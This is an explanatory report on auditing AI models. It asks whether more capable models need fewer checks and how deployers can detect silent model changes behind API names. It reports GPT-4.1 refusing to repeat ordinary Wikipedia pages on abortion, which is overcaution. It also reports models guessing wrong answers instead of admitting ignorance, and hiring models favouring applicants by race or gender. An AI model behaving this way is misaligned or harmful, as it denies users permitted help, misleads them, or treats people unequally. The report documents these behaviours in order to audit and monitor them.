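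Adding version numbers would cost little and would let readers see when an audit no longer matches the tool in use. The more ambitious reforms would make audits more expensive, which would give New York employers another reason to decide that the law does not cover their tools, as long as that decision is left to them.

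## Do more capable models need fewer checks?

Thorough audits are expensive, and the models they test keep improving. A hospital or employer may reasonably ask whether it would protect people better by buying a stronger model and checking it less.

### The argument from capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that sufficiently capable models would make their separate tests of reliability redundant. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can't be wrong more often for one group than for another. The researchers reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

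A defender of the argument doesn't need perfection, though. Reconstructed in its strongest form, the case for fewer checks has four premises:

1. More capable models make fewer errors.
2. The improvement carries over to the deployer's own task and to every group of users.
3. Bias falls along with error.
4. The errors that remain are no harder to catch than the old ones.

If all four hold, each check prevents less harm as models improve, and eventually too little to justify doing it. Checks also delay replies, which can hurt patients. People make mistakes and discriminate too, so a fair comparison is between the model and the doctor or recruiter who would otherwise decide. A strong model could also do much of the remaining checking.

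Even researchers who want more safety testing accept parts of this argument. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give harmful medical advice. In a 2026 revision, they ask "compared with what?", because many patients struggle to see a specialist and going without advice can harm them. They also say that clinicians can't keep reviewing each recommendation individually as the number grows.

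### Fewer errors on average

Newer models make fewer errors on most tests. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with four variations testing the same skill. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

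A deployer needs the right answer every time, so the researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The top five averaged 86% on this measure. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
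| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Scores inevitably drop somewhat when passing requires 16 right answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Errors like these are easier to find, since a tester who asks the question once will probably see the failure.

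OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer versions were more accurate and much more consistent than their older ones, which supports the argument from capability. The pattern is less clear among models from the same company. Google's mid-range Neon scored above its flagship, Carbon, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

The questions also make models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set, a lower share than the best models did.

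Rabanser and colleagues report less progress in their study of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times per model. Overall reliability rose only slightly over those two years, while accuracy improved much more. The newer models' confidence estimates were better, and they broke fewer rules. But they were not much more consistent from run to run, and small models were often as consistent as large ones.

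Part of this result comes from how the team defines consistency. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. If a model improves from no successes to four out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, although any user would prefer the improved version. The trend could therefore be flat even if models fail much less often.

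Consistency still matters to a deployer that wants to check less. Suppose two models each complete 90% of tasks, but one always fails on the same 10% and the other fails on a different 10% each time. With the first model, staff can send the tasks it fails to a person and leave the rest unchecked. With the second, they would have to check every task to catch the failures.

### Whether the gains reach the deployed task

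A model with a better average score won't necessarily do better on a particular task. Wu and colleagues tested this for medical advice, using 31 models and 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for help. They had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. The best model made about 12 severe errors across the 100 cases and the worst made about 40, while recommending only reassurance every time would have produced 29.

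The models' safety scores correlated with their scores on a set of hard science questions (0.61) and with their ratings in a public vote between chatbots (0.64). Each of these general measures accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety scores. A model's age, size and ability to reason before answering did not significantly predict its safety score.

These figures partly support both sides. A buyer who chose a model by its general scores alone would tend to get a safer one, but could easily get one that was less safe than expected. The correlations might be higher across a wider range of models, since the major laboratories had released all 31 within about a year. The best model also scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten physicians who worked without AI.

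Images are a clearer example of uneven progress. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96.1% of visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models process images better, but Kelly and colleagues still traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. A clinic can't assume that an assistant it uses to read typed messages will be as accurate when patients start sending photographs.

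A new version can also get worse at one task while improving overall. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the firm's general index. It scored 14 points lower on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. Omissions also made up 77% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice.

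Deployers may also run a model at a cheaper setting than the one used for its published score. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of families it got right all 16 times fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The loss was largest in mathematics and rule-following, and almost none of it was in vision.

Even a large improvement on the right task can miss a small group. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users write in a language it handles badly, and it gives them wrong answers 8% of the time. A new model cuts the error rate for everyone else from 3.8% to 0.6% but leaves theirs at 8%. The overall rate falls from 4% to 1%, but the small group's error rate goes from about twice everyone else's to about 13 times.

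### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model with more factual knowledge can still do harm by guessing when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis measures this guessing with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. In most of the other cases in that group, the model responds that it doesn't know.

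The guessing rate does not fall steadily as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 5 points higher on the general index, but its guessing rate rose to 59%. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes the same pattern at Google. Carbon scored 9 points higher than Argon, which Google had released a few weeks earlier, but its guessing rate was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon.

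A model that knows more can still give more wrong answers if it guesses more often when it doesn't know. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 10% of the rest gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions. If another model answers 65% correctly but guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, that figure is 21%.

A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model useful. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Carbon guessed more than Argon but still led the firm's combined score for knowledge and guessing when it came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). An assistant that searches a hospital's guidelines may also guess much less than the model alone, which the deployer has to test with questions that the guidelines don't answer.

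### Bias across model generations

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a large paired test that provides the best evidence that bias changes between model generations. The researchers wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models from eight companies acted as hiring managers and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

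A positive gap in this table means that white names got more interviews:

| Model | Released | Gap (percentage points) | Only the white name got a yes | Only the Black name got a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) | 428 | 467 |
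| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | 871 | 904 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that clearly favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names even after a correction for testing many models, two more did so only without it, and four showed no significant gap. The pattern was similar for gender, which was tested in 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten later models favoured women by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

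Some results fit the argument from capability. The racial gap in OpenAI's models went from +2.12 to −0.61 and then to roughly zero. Meta's larger Llama model had a much smaller racial gap than its smaller one. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests of newer models, no gap survived correction. A model could also have some bias and still do better than human employers, who favoured white names by 1.6 points in the field experiment that inspired the test.

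But the results don't show that bias keeps shrinking. The average racial gap, ignoring direction, was about 1.0 point for models released in 2024, 0.5 for 2025 and 0.9 for 2026. The newest model, GLM-5.1, had the second-largest gap among the later models. A preference for Black names is also unequal treatment. An employer that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama-3.1-8B would have exchanged one bias for a larger one in the opposite direction.

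Release date is also a poor measure of capability. A company can release a small model long after a stronger one, and several of the models here, including GPT-5.4-mini, are the smaller versions in their families. Gao and colleagues also turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. They suggest, but did not test, that companies' later training, which teaches a model how to behave, first overcorrected the old bias and then became more accurate. If this explanation is right, the bias fell because developers worked on it, and they would need bias tests to know whether they had succeeded.

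GPT-5.4-mini's result also shows that an average can miss many changed decisions. Changing the name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 1,396 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes favoured the two groups almost equally, but each one meant that an equally qualified person was turned down. Gemma changed its decision in only 547 pairs, but those changes clearly favoured Black names.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names. The researchers set the temperature to zero, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that answers can still vary at that setting because of rounding and the load on the provider's servers.

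### Implicit associations

A model can also pass direct tests of bias and still make stereotyped associations. Bai and colleagues showed this for GPT-4 in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of a 2025 paper. GPT-4 looked unbiased on three leading bias benchmarks. The researchers then adapted the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure associations that people may not admit to. In the adapted version, as described in *Could you be wrong* (2025), the tester gives a model two names, such as John and Sara, and asks it to match words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen" to them. Most of the models tested matched the words along racial, gender or other stereotypes.

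More capability may not remove these associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that increasing training data and model size reduced openly expressed bias but tended to increase implicit bias. However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering reduces implicit bias in some cases.

Word matching is weaker evidence of bias than a paired test of real decisions. The model must divide words between two names with nothing else to distinguish them, so it can use little except stereotypes. A model that matches "kitchen" with Sara may still judge her résumé fairly. The finding matters more as a warning about tests, because developers may have trained a model to answer familiar questions about bias without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

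### More use and more missed errors

Suppose a hospital group's assistant answers 10,000 questions a month and is wrong 4% of the time. A new model cuts the error rate to 1%, so the group uses it for ten times as many questions. Wrong answers rise from 400 a month to 1,000.

Each patient who asks the new model a question is still a quarter as likely to get a wrong answer, and many of the new users may previously have had no advice at all. But the total harm that a good check could prevent has grown, while some of the work of checking, such as writing a grading standard, stays the same however many people use the assistant.

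The people who review the answers may also change. Suppose reviewers caught 80% of errors when 4% of answers were wrong. After months of seeing almost nothing but good answers, they catch only 40%:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a month | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong answers | 400 (4%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors that reach patients | 80 (0.8%) | 600 (0.6%) |

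The model's error rate fell by three-quarters, but the rate of errors reaching patients fell by only a quarter. If the group had dismissed its reviewers because the new model made fewer errors, 1% of answers would have reached patients with an error, compared with 0.8% under the old model with attentive reviewers.

The same numbers also support the case for fewer checks. If each review costs $5, the cost of catching one error has risen from about $156 to $1,250, because errors are a quarter as common and reviewers miss a larger share of them. The hospital might prevent more harm by spending that money on nurses. Its decision should depend on how the errors affect patients, since $1,250 is a low price for preventing a missed emergency but a high one for correcting a clumsy sentence.

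### What reviewers notice

The fall from 80% to 40% is invented, but experiments show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses. A clinician with a long queue of drafts to check may respond just as hastily.

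Reviewing text is harder in some ways than finding a tool in a picture. In the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught at most a third of the errors planted in drafted messages. Wu and colleagues warn that more capable models can increase the risk, because people come to trust them and an incomplete answer can look like a complete one.

Strong models' errors can also be small. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. As rated by a model judge, OpenAI's models expressed doubt in only 7% of their wrong answers, and Anthropic's in 39%. A reviewer who checked only the answers where the model sounded unsure would miss most of these errors.

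A reviewer's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to where models make mistakes. People did worst on logic questions that models almost always solved, and did well at counting objects, where models struggled. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the kinds that people did better on. Staff who check only the cases that look hard to them could therefore miss errors in cases that look easy.

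People can also ignore a model when it is right. In the 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues randomly varied which resources 101 physicians could use for each of six cases. The physicians wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4, but many barely used it, and they often left out good recommendations it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and the model's. The physicians and the model made different mistakes, so combining their recommendations could help, but simply putting a person at the end of the process did not achieve this.

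### Letting models do the checking

A second model can read every answer without getting bored. Wu and colleagues had models revise other models' medical advice to reduce harm. In the first version of the study, the best teams of three scored 8 points higher on safety than the best single models. In the revised version, a model from another company was a better reviewer than the model that had written the advice, by 2.6 points on average. But a weak final reviewer could make good advice worse.

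Different models still share some mistakes. On one spatial question in Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of the 18 models failed, although they seldom failed the three similar questions. If two models would make the same mistake, using one to review the other gives false confidence.

A model judge is also more dependable when it has a specific question to answer. Wu and colleagues' judge checked whether an answer included each action on a list that physicians had rated, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites research in which several models simply scored answers on a scale and barely agreed with each other. Experts therefore still have to write the standard, even if models read most of the answers.

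### Reducing checks as a system earns it

A deployer can reduce checks in response to its own results, without relying on a model's reputation, and restore them when something changes. Factories have long done this. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a simple plan for it in 1943. Applied to an assistant, it could work like this:

1. Reviewers check every answer until they have seen 100 in a row without an error.
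2. They then check a random 10% of answers.
3. When they find an error, they return to checking every answer until they have again seen 100 in a row without one.

The plan adjusts to the error rate without anyone having to know it. If the assistant is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers notice every error, each period of full checking averages about 173 answers, and the period of light checking that follows averages about 1,000, of which reviewers read 100. They read 273 of every 1,173 answers, or 23%. If the error rate rises to 4%, the full-checking periods grow to about 1,457 answers and the light ones shrink to 250, so reviewers read 87%.

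The plan fails if reviewers are not paying attention:

| True error rate | Share of errors noticed in checked answers | Share of answers checked | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 100% | 87% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 40% | 14% | 0.9% |
| 4% | 40% | 36% | 3.4% |

Under the plan, reviewers who miss most errors would get less to check, because they report long runs of apparently clean answers. The deployer should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch before it reduces any checks. It can plant known errors among the drafts, as airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, but someone must remove them before a patient sees them.

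Dodge's plan treats all defects alike, but a hospital shouldn't. By the rule of three, 100 clean answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, which may be acceptable for questions about parking but not for questions about bleeding. The hospital could keep full review for high-risk conversations and reduce checks on the others only after a run of clean answers. Reviewers who read one answer at a time can't see whether the assistant treats two groups differently, so before reducing checks, an employer could also require a paired test that rules out any gap between groups larger than a limit it has set in advance.

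Rabanser and colleagues recommend something similar for agents. An organisation would set minimum levels of consistency and safety for moving an agent from a trial to real work, and would demand more of an agent that acts without human approval. They also warn that developers could train a system to do well on the chosen measures without fixing its faults. Utah's prescription pilots already reduce physicians' checks in stages, though after far fewer cases than are needed to rule out rare harms.

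A deployer should return to full checking after any significant change to the model, instructions or documents, even if the provider calls it an improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4o update looked better on most tests, but the company had to withdraw it. However, a deployer with a long clean record would have to pay for full checking again after each upgrade, and might keep an inferior model to avoid the cost. It could shorten the period of full checking, though not skip it, by first running the new version on stored cases that experts have already graded.

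## When the model behind a name changes

A deployer can return to full checking after a model change only if it knows about the change, and the model name it sends with each request may not reveal it. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. Together AI recorded the switch in its public changelog, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, but a hospital whose software still requested the old model could easily have missed it.

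### What "the same model" can mean

Sharing a name is the weakest sense in which two models can be the same, as Together AI's switch shows. A stricter definition requires the same weights. Under that definition, the switch would count as a change of model, but what happened to Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X would not. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that X users got a version of Grok with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

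The same weights and system prompt don't guarantee the same answers, because the software and chips that run the model also affect them. When Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers in 2025, Claude's answers got worse although nobody had retrained it. Defining "the same model" to require identical serving software and chips would cover that fault, but it would also count every new chip or faster program as a new model, even if users could never tell the difference. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a model met this definition, because they can't inspect the servers.

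*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers instead. Two services are the same for a given task if they give each possible answer to its prompts with the same probability. Suppose a triage assistant calls a borderline message urgent 70% of the time in March. If the figure is still 70% in September, the assistant has not changed for that message, even if two particular answers differ. If the figure has fallen to 50%, it has changed, whichever layer is responsible.

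This definition suits an auditor best because audits measure answers, but it is stricter than most audits need. A new version that ended every reply with a different pleasantry would fail the test even if its error rate were the same. A deployer mainly needs to know whether the error rate and the gaps between groups have changed on its own cases.

### Aliases and snapshots

Providers usually offer two kinds of model name. An alias, such as "gpt-4o", points to whichever version the provider currently chooses. In the summer of 2025, for example, DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek-V3-0324. A snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", refers to one dated version that the provider says will not change. Providers can still redirect a name that includes a version number, as Together AI did with one ending in "v0.3".

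Using a snapshot's name is called pinning, and many developers don't do it. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) used a program to check the code of 692 open-source projects that use language models for risky habits. It flagged unpinned models in 381 projects (55%), more than any other problem. The figure is rough. When people checked a sample of files, about one in seven of these flags was wrong, and the program had missed a similar share of real cases. Open-source projects may also differ from hospital software. A deployer that buys an assistant should ask its supplier whether the code pins the model.

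Pinning lets a deployer choose when to move to a new version, so it can test that version on stored cases first. But the deployer may miss improvements that users of the alias get automatically.

Pinning fixes only the model, and only as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it. The deployer's supplier can still rewrite the system prompt or replace the document store, and the provider can still change its filters or introduce a fault in its servers. Providers also retire old snapshots, so everyone eventually has to switch to another version.

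### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable next word, rounding can lead to different answers to the same prompt. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

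A provider's servers process different customers' requests together in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the model adds numbers, and therefore its output. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that traced most of the variation between responses to identical requests to batch size and proposed software whose results don't depend on it. Identical requests may also run on different types of chip, which adds further variation.

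The resulting differences are tiny, so they change the choice of word only when two words are almost tied. Rounding will never matter if "urgent" has a probability of 90%, but if "urgent" has 48.001% and "routine" has 47.999%, rounding on a busy server could switch the answer, and every later word may then differ too. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a new model. The variation also occurs mainly in borderline cases, where a second answer may be most useful to a nurse.

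### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on several tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime (divisible only by itself and 1), and half of them were.

| Model and instruction | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% right | 51.1% right |
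| GPT-4, asked only for the answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for the answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

GPT-4's June version almost always answered that a number was not prime, which was correct for half the numbers tested. It also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, about the length of "[No]". When the prompt left out that instruction, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about nine points. Over the same three months, GPT-3.5's accuracy with the instruction rose by 27 points.

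Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. In their account, a model gains its capabilities during a long and expensive first stage of training. Companies then regularly repeat cheaper training that affects which capabilities the model shows for a given prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them not prime. They concluded that both versions were guessing, in opposite directions. Even when the March version wrote out its steps, it listed the divisors it should try without dividing by them.

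Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, but the two tests used different kinds of non-primes. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30 so that models couldn't take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could tell that 16,450 was not prime because it ends in 0. It could probably do simple checks like this but not a full primality test, and the June version no longer did the simple checks when asked.

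The distinction between capability and behaviour matters when repairing an assistant, because a new prompt may bring back the right answers if the capability is still there. Narayanan and Kapoor later summed up their finding as a need for "slightly different prompts". But they agreed that changes in behaviour can break products that depend on the old behaviour, and a patient who gets a wrong answer isn't helped by the fact that a different prompt would have produced the right one.

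The study's programming task shows that the same change can harm one assistant and not another. GPT-4's June version tended to add extra text around its code, and the test counted a program as a failure if it could not run exactly as written. The extra text would also break software that runs the model's output automatically, though a programmer who copied out the code would hardly notice it.

Both snapshots were available during the study, so a developer who had pinned the March version could keep the old behaviour for a while. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months at the time.

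### Longer records of change

Two snapshots can show that a model changed but not when. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Some answers, such as who was likely to win, should have changed with the news, while others, such as a candidate's past voting record, should have stayed the same. The team also asked 32 unrelated questions in maths, medicine and general knowledge. If only the election answers shifted, the provider might have changed its election safeguards. If the unrelated answers shifted too, that would suggest a broader update.

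The team found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but lasting. The researchers used aliases for OpenAI's and Google's models, so some shifts in those models may have come from the provider pointing the alias to a new version. They used dated versions for Anthropic's models.

The team compared answers from different days by converting each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and measuring the angle between the lists. This method can detect that an answer has changed, but not whether it has become less accurate. The researchers spent more than $33,000 on the study, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Few deployers could spend that much on monitoring alone.

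*Changing Tunes* (2026) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on political topics. It found small shifts, often when a new version came out.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public project that monitors what models refuse to write. The project prompts each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and counts the refusals. It always uses the same version of each page, so that an edit on Wikipedia isn't mistaken for a change in the model. The tests first ran every two weeks and now run weekly.

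In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic about Israel's image abroad rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. The abortion increase is weak evidence of a change because it came from two pages, which implies that the category held only about ten. If two refusals were spread at random over 20 requests, with ten requests in each round, both would fall in the later round about 24% of the time.

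GPT-4.1 also began to refuse more pages about abortion, and the team checked this by sending some of them 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | Explicit refusals in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

The regular test had never recorded a refusal for "Anti-abortion movements", although the model now refused it three times out of four. A single try per page can therefore miss a strong tendency to refuse. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals probably increased. The repeated tries only partly support this, because there were no similar repeats from before the rise for comparison.

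The reason for the increase is even less certain. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but OpenAI had announced no change, and the team could only speculate about a connection. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa, who helped create AI Watchman, and Engler (2026) add that GPT-5's refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. They caution that the data "cannot prove a definitive causal link" to company policy.

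### Detecting a change with one letter

Asking thousands of questions is an expensive way to detect that a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues found that a single-letter prompt is often enough. Their method uses log probabilities, which some services return along with the answer. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). A probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69, and a probability of 5% has a log probability of −3.00.

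The method has five steps:

1. Send the model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the top candidates (usually between five and 20 of them).
2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods, since rounding makes the numbers vary slightly. In the laboratory tests, the team used ten replies from each period.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
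4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring its sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the statistic S.
5. Use a permutation test to find out whether S is larger than chance would produce.

In symbols, if a₁ to aₙ are the first period's averages for n tokens and b₁ to bₙ are the second period's:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

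Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | March average | September average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.70 | −0.90 | 0.20 |
| "The" | −1.60 | −1.40 | 0.20 |
| "X" | −3.00 | −3.50 | 0.50 |

S is 0.90 / 3, or 0.30. For the permutation test, a computer repeatedly splits all 20 replies at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S each time. If the model has not changed, dividing the replies by month is no different from dividing them at random, so many of the random splits should give an S of 0.30 or more. If only four in 1,000 do, chance is an unlikely explanation.

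A one-letter prompt such as "x" can reveal a change in how a model answers medical questions, because further training usually adjusts all of the weights, and this slightly alters the model's response to every prompt. Longer prompts were only about one percentage point better at detecting changes.

### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small downloadable models. They had given some copies a little extra training and had added noise to the weights of others or deleted some of their weights. The team compared its method with two alternatives. One asked 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from a well-known exam for language models, and the other was Gao, Liang and Guestrin's method. The score in this table is the probability that a changed model produces a larger statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1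 is perfect:

| Method | Score | 95% confidence interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the one-letter method may not be more accurate than the exam, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. The team designed the benchmark and included many very small changes, which its method is especially good at finding. Some of those changes might never affect a deployer's results.

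The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They had no way to know when a model had changed, so they counted only shifts far larger than an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The original weights are fixed, but a hosting company can compress them, alter its software or substitute another version. Open-weight models also made up most of the sample. Seven companies that host them accounted for 34 changes in 31.5 years of combined monitoring, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure accounted for three in 11.3 years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year.

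None of the changes occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is good evidence that OpenAI's models were fairly stable. But the endpoints were monitored for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4 large changes per endpoint per year.

The team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

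### Comparing whole answers

Most services don't provide log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. Model equality testing, the main alternative, needs only the text of the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from two sources, such as the same service in March and September. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, and calculate:

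distance = average matches within the first set + average matches within the second set − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose two March answers match at 60 positions on average, and so do two September answers, but a March answer and a September answer match at only 50. The distance is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50 = 20. If the service had not changed, all three averages would be about 60 and the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test can again show whether the distance is larger than chance would produce.

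In simulations, the method typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. When someone substituted a different model, the method detected the change nearly every time, unless the two models were closely related.

An auditor can also compare a service with the original weights, which can reveal a difference that has been there from the start. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either of two common levels of numerical precision as genuine, and 11 endpoints still failed. On one task, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine companies tested and one of those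 that passed every test.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a related method that compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a copy of the model that the auditor runs. The method needs the original weights, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude.

Model equality testing scored lower than the one-letter method in Chauvin's comparison, but deployers can run it on their own prompts, so it covers the kind of answers they rely on. A hospital, for example, could run it on 25 typical patient messages sent through its whole assistant.

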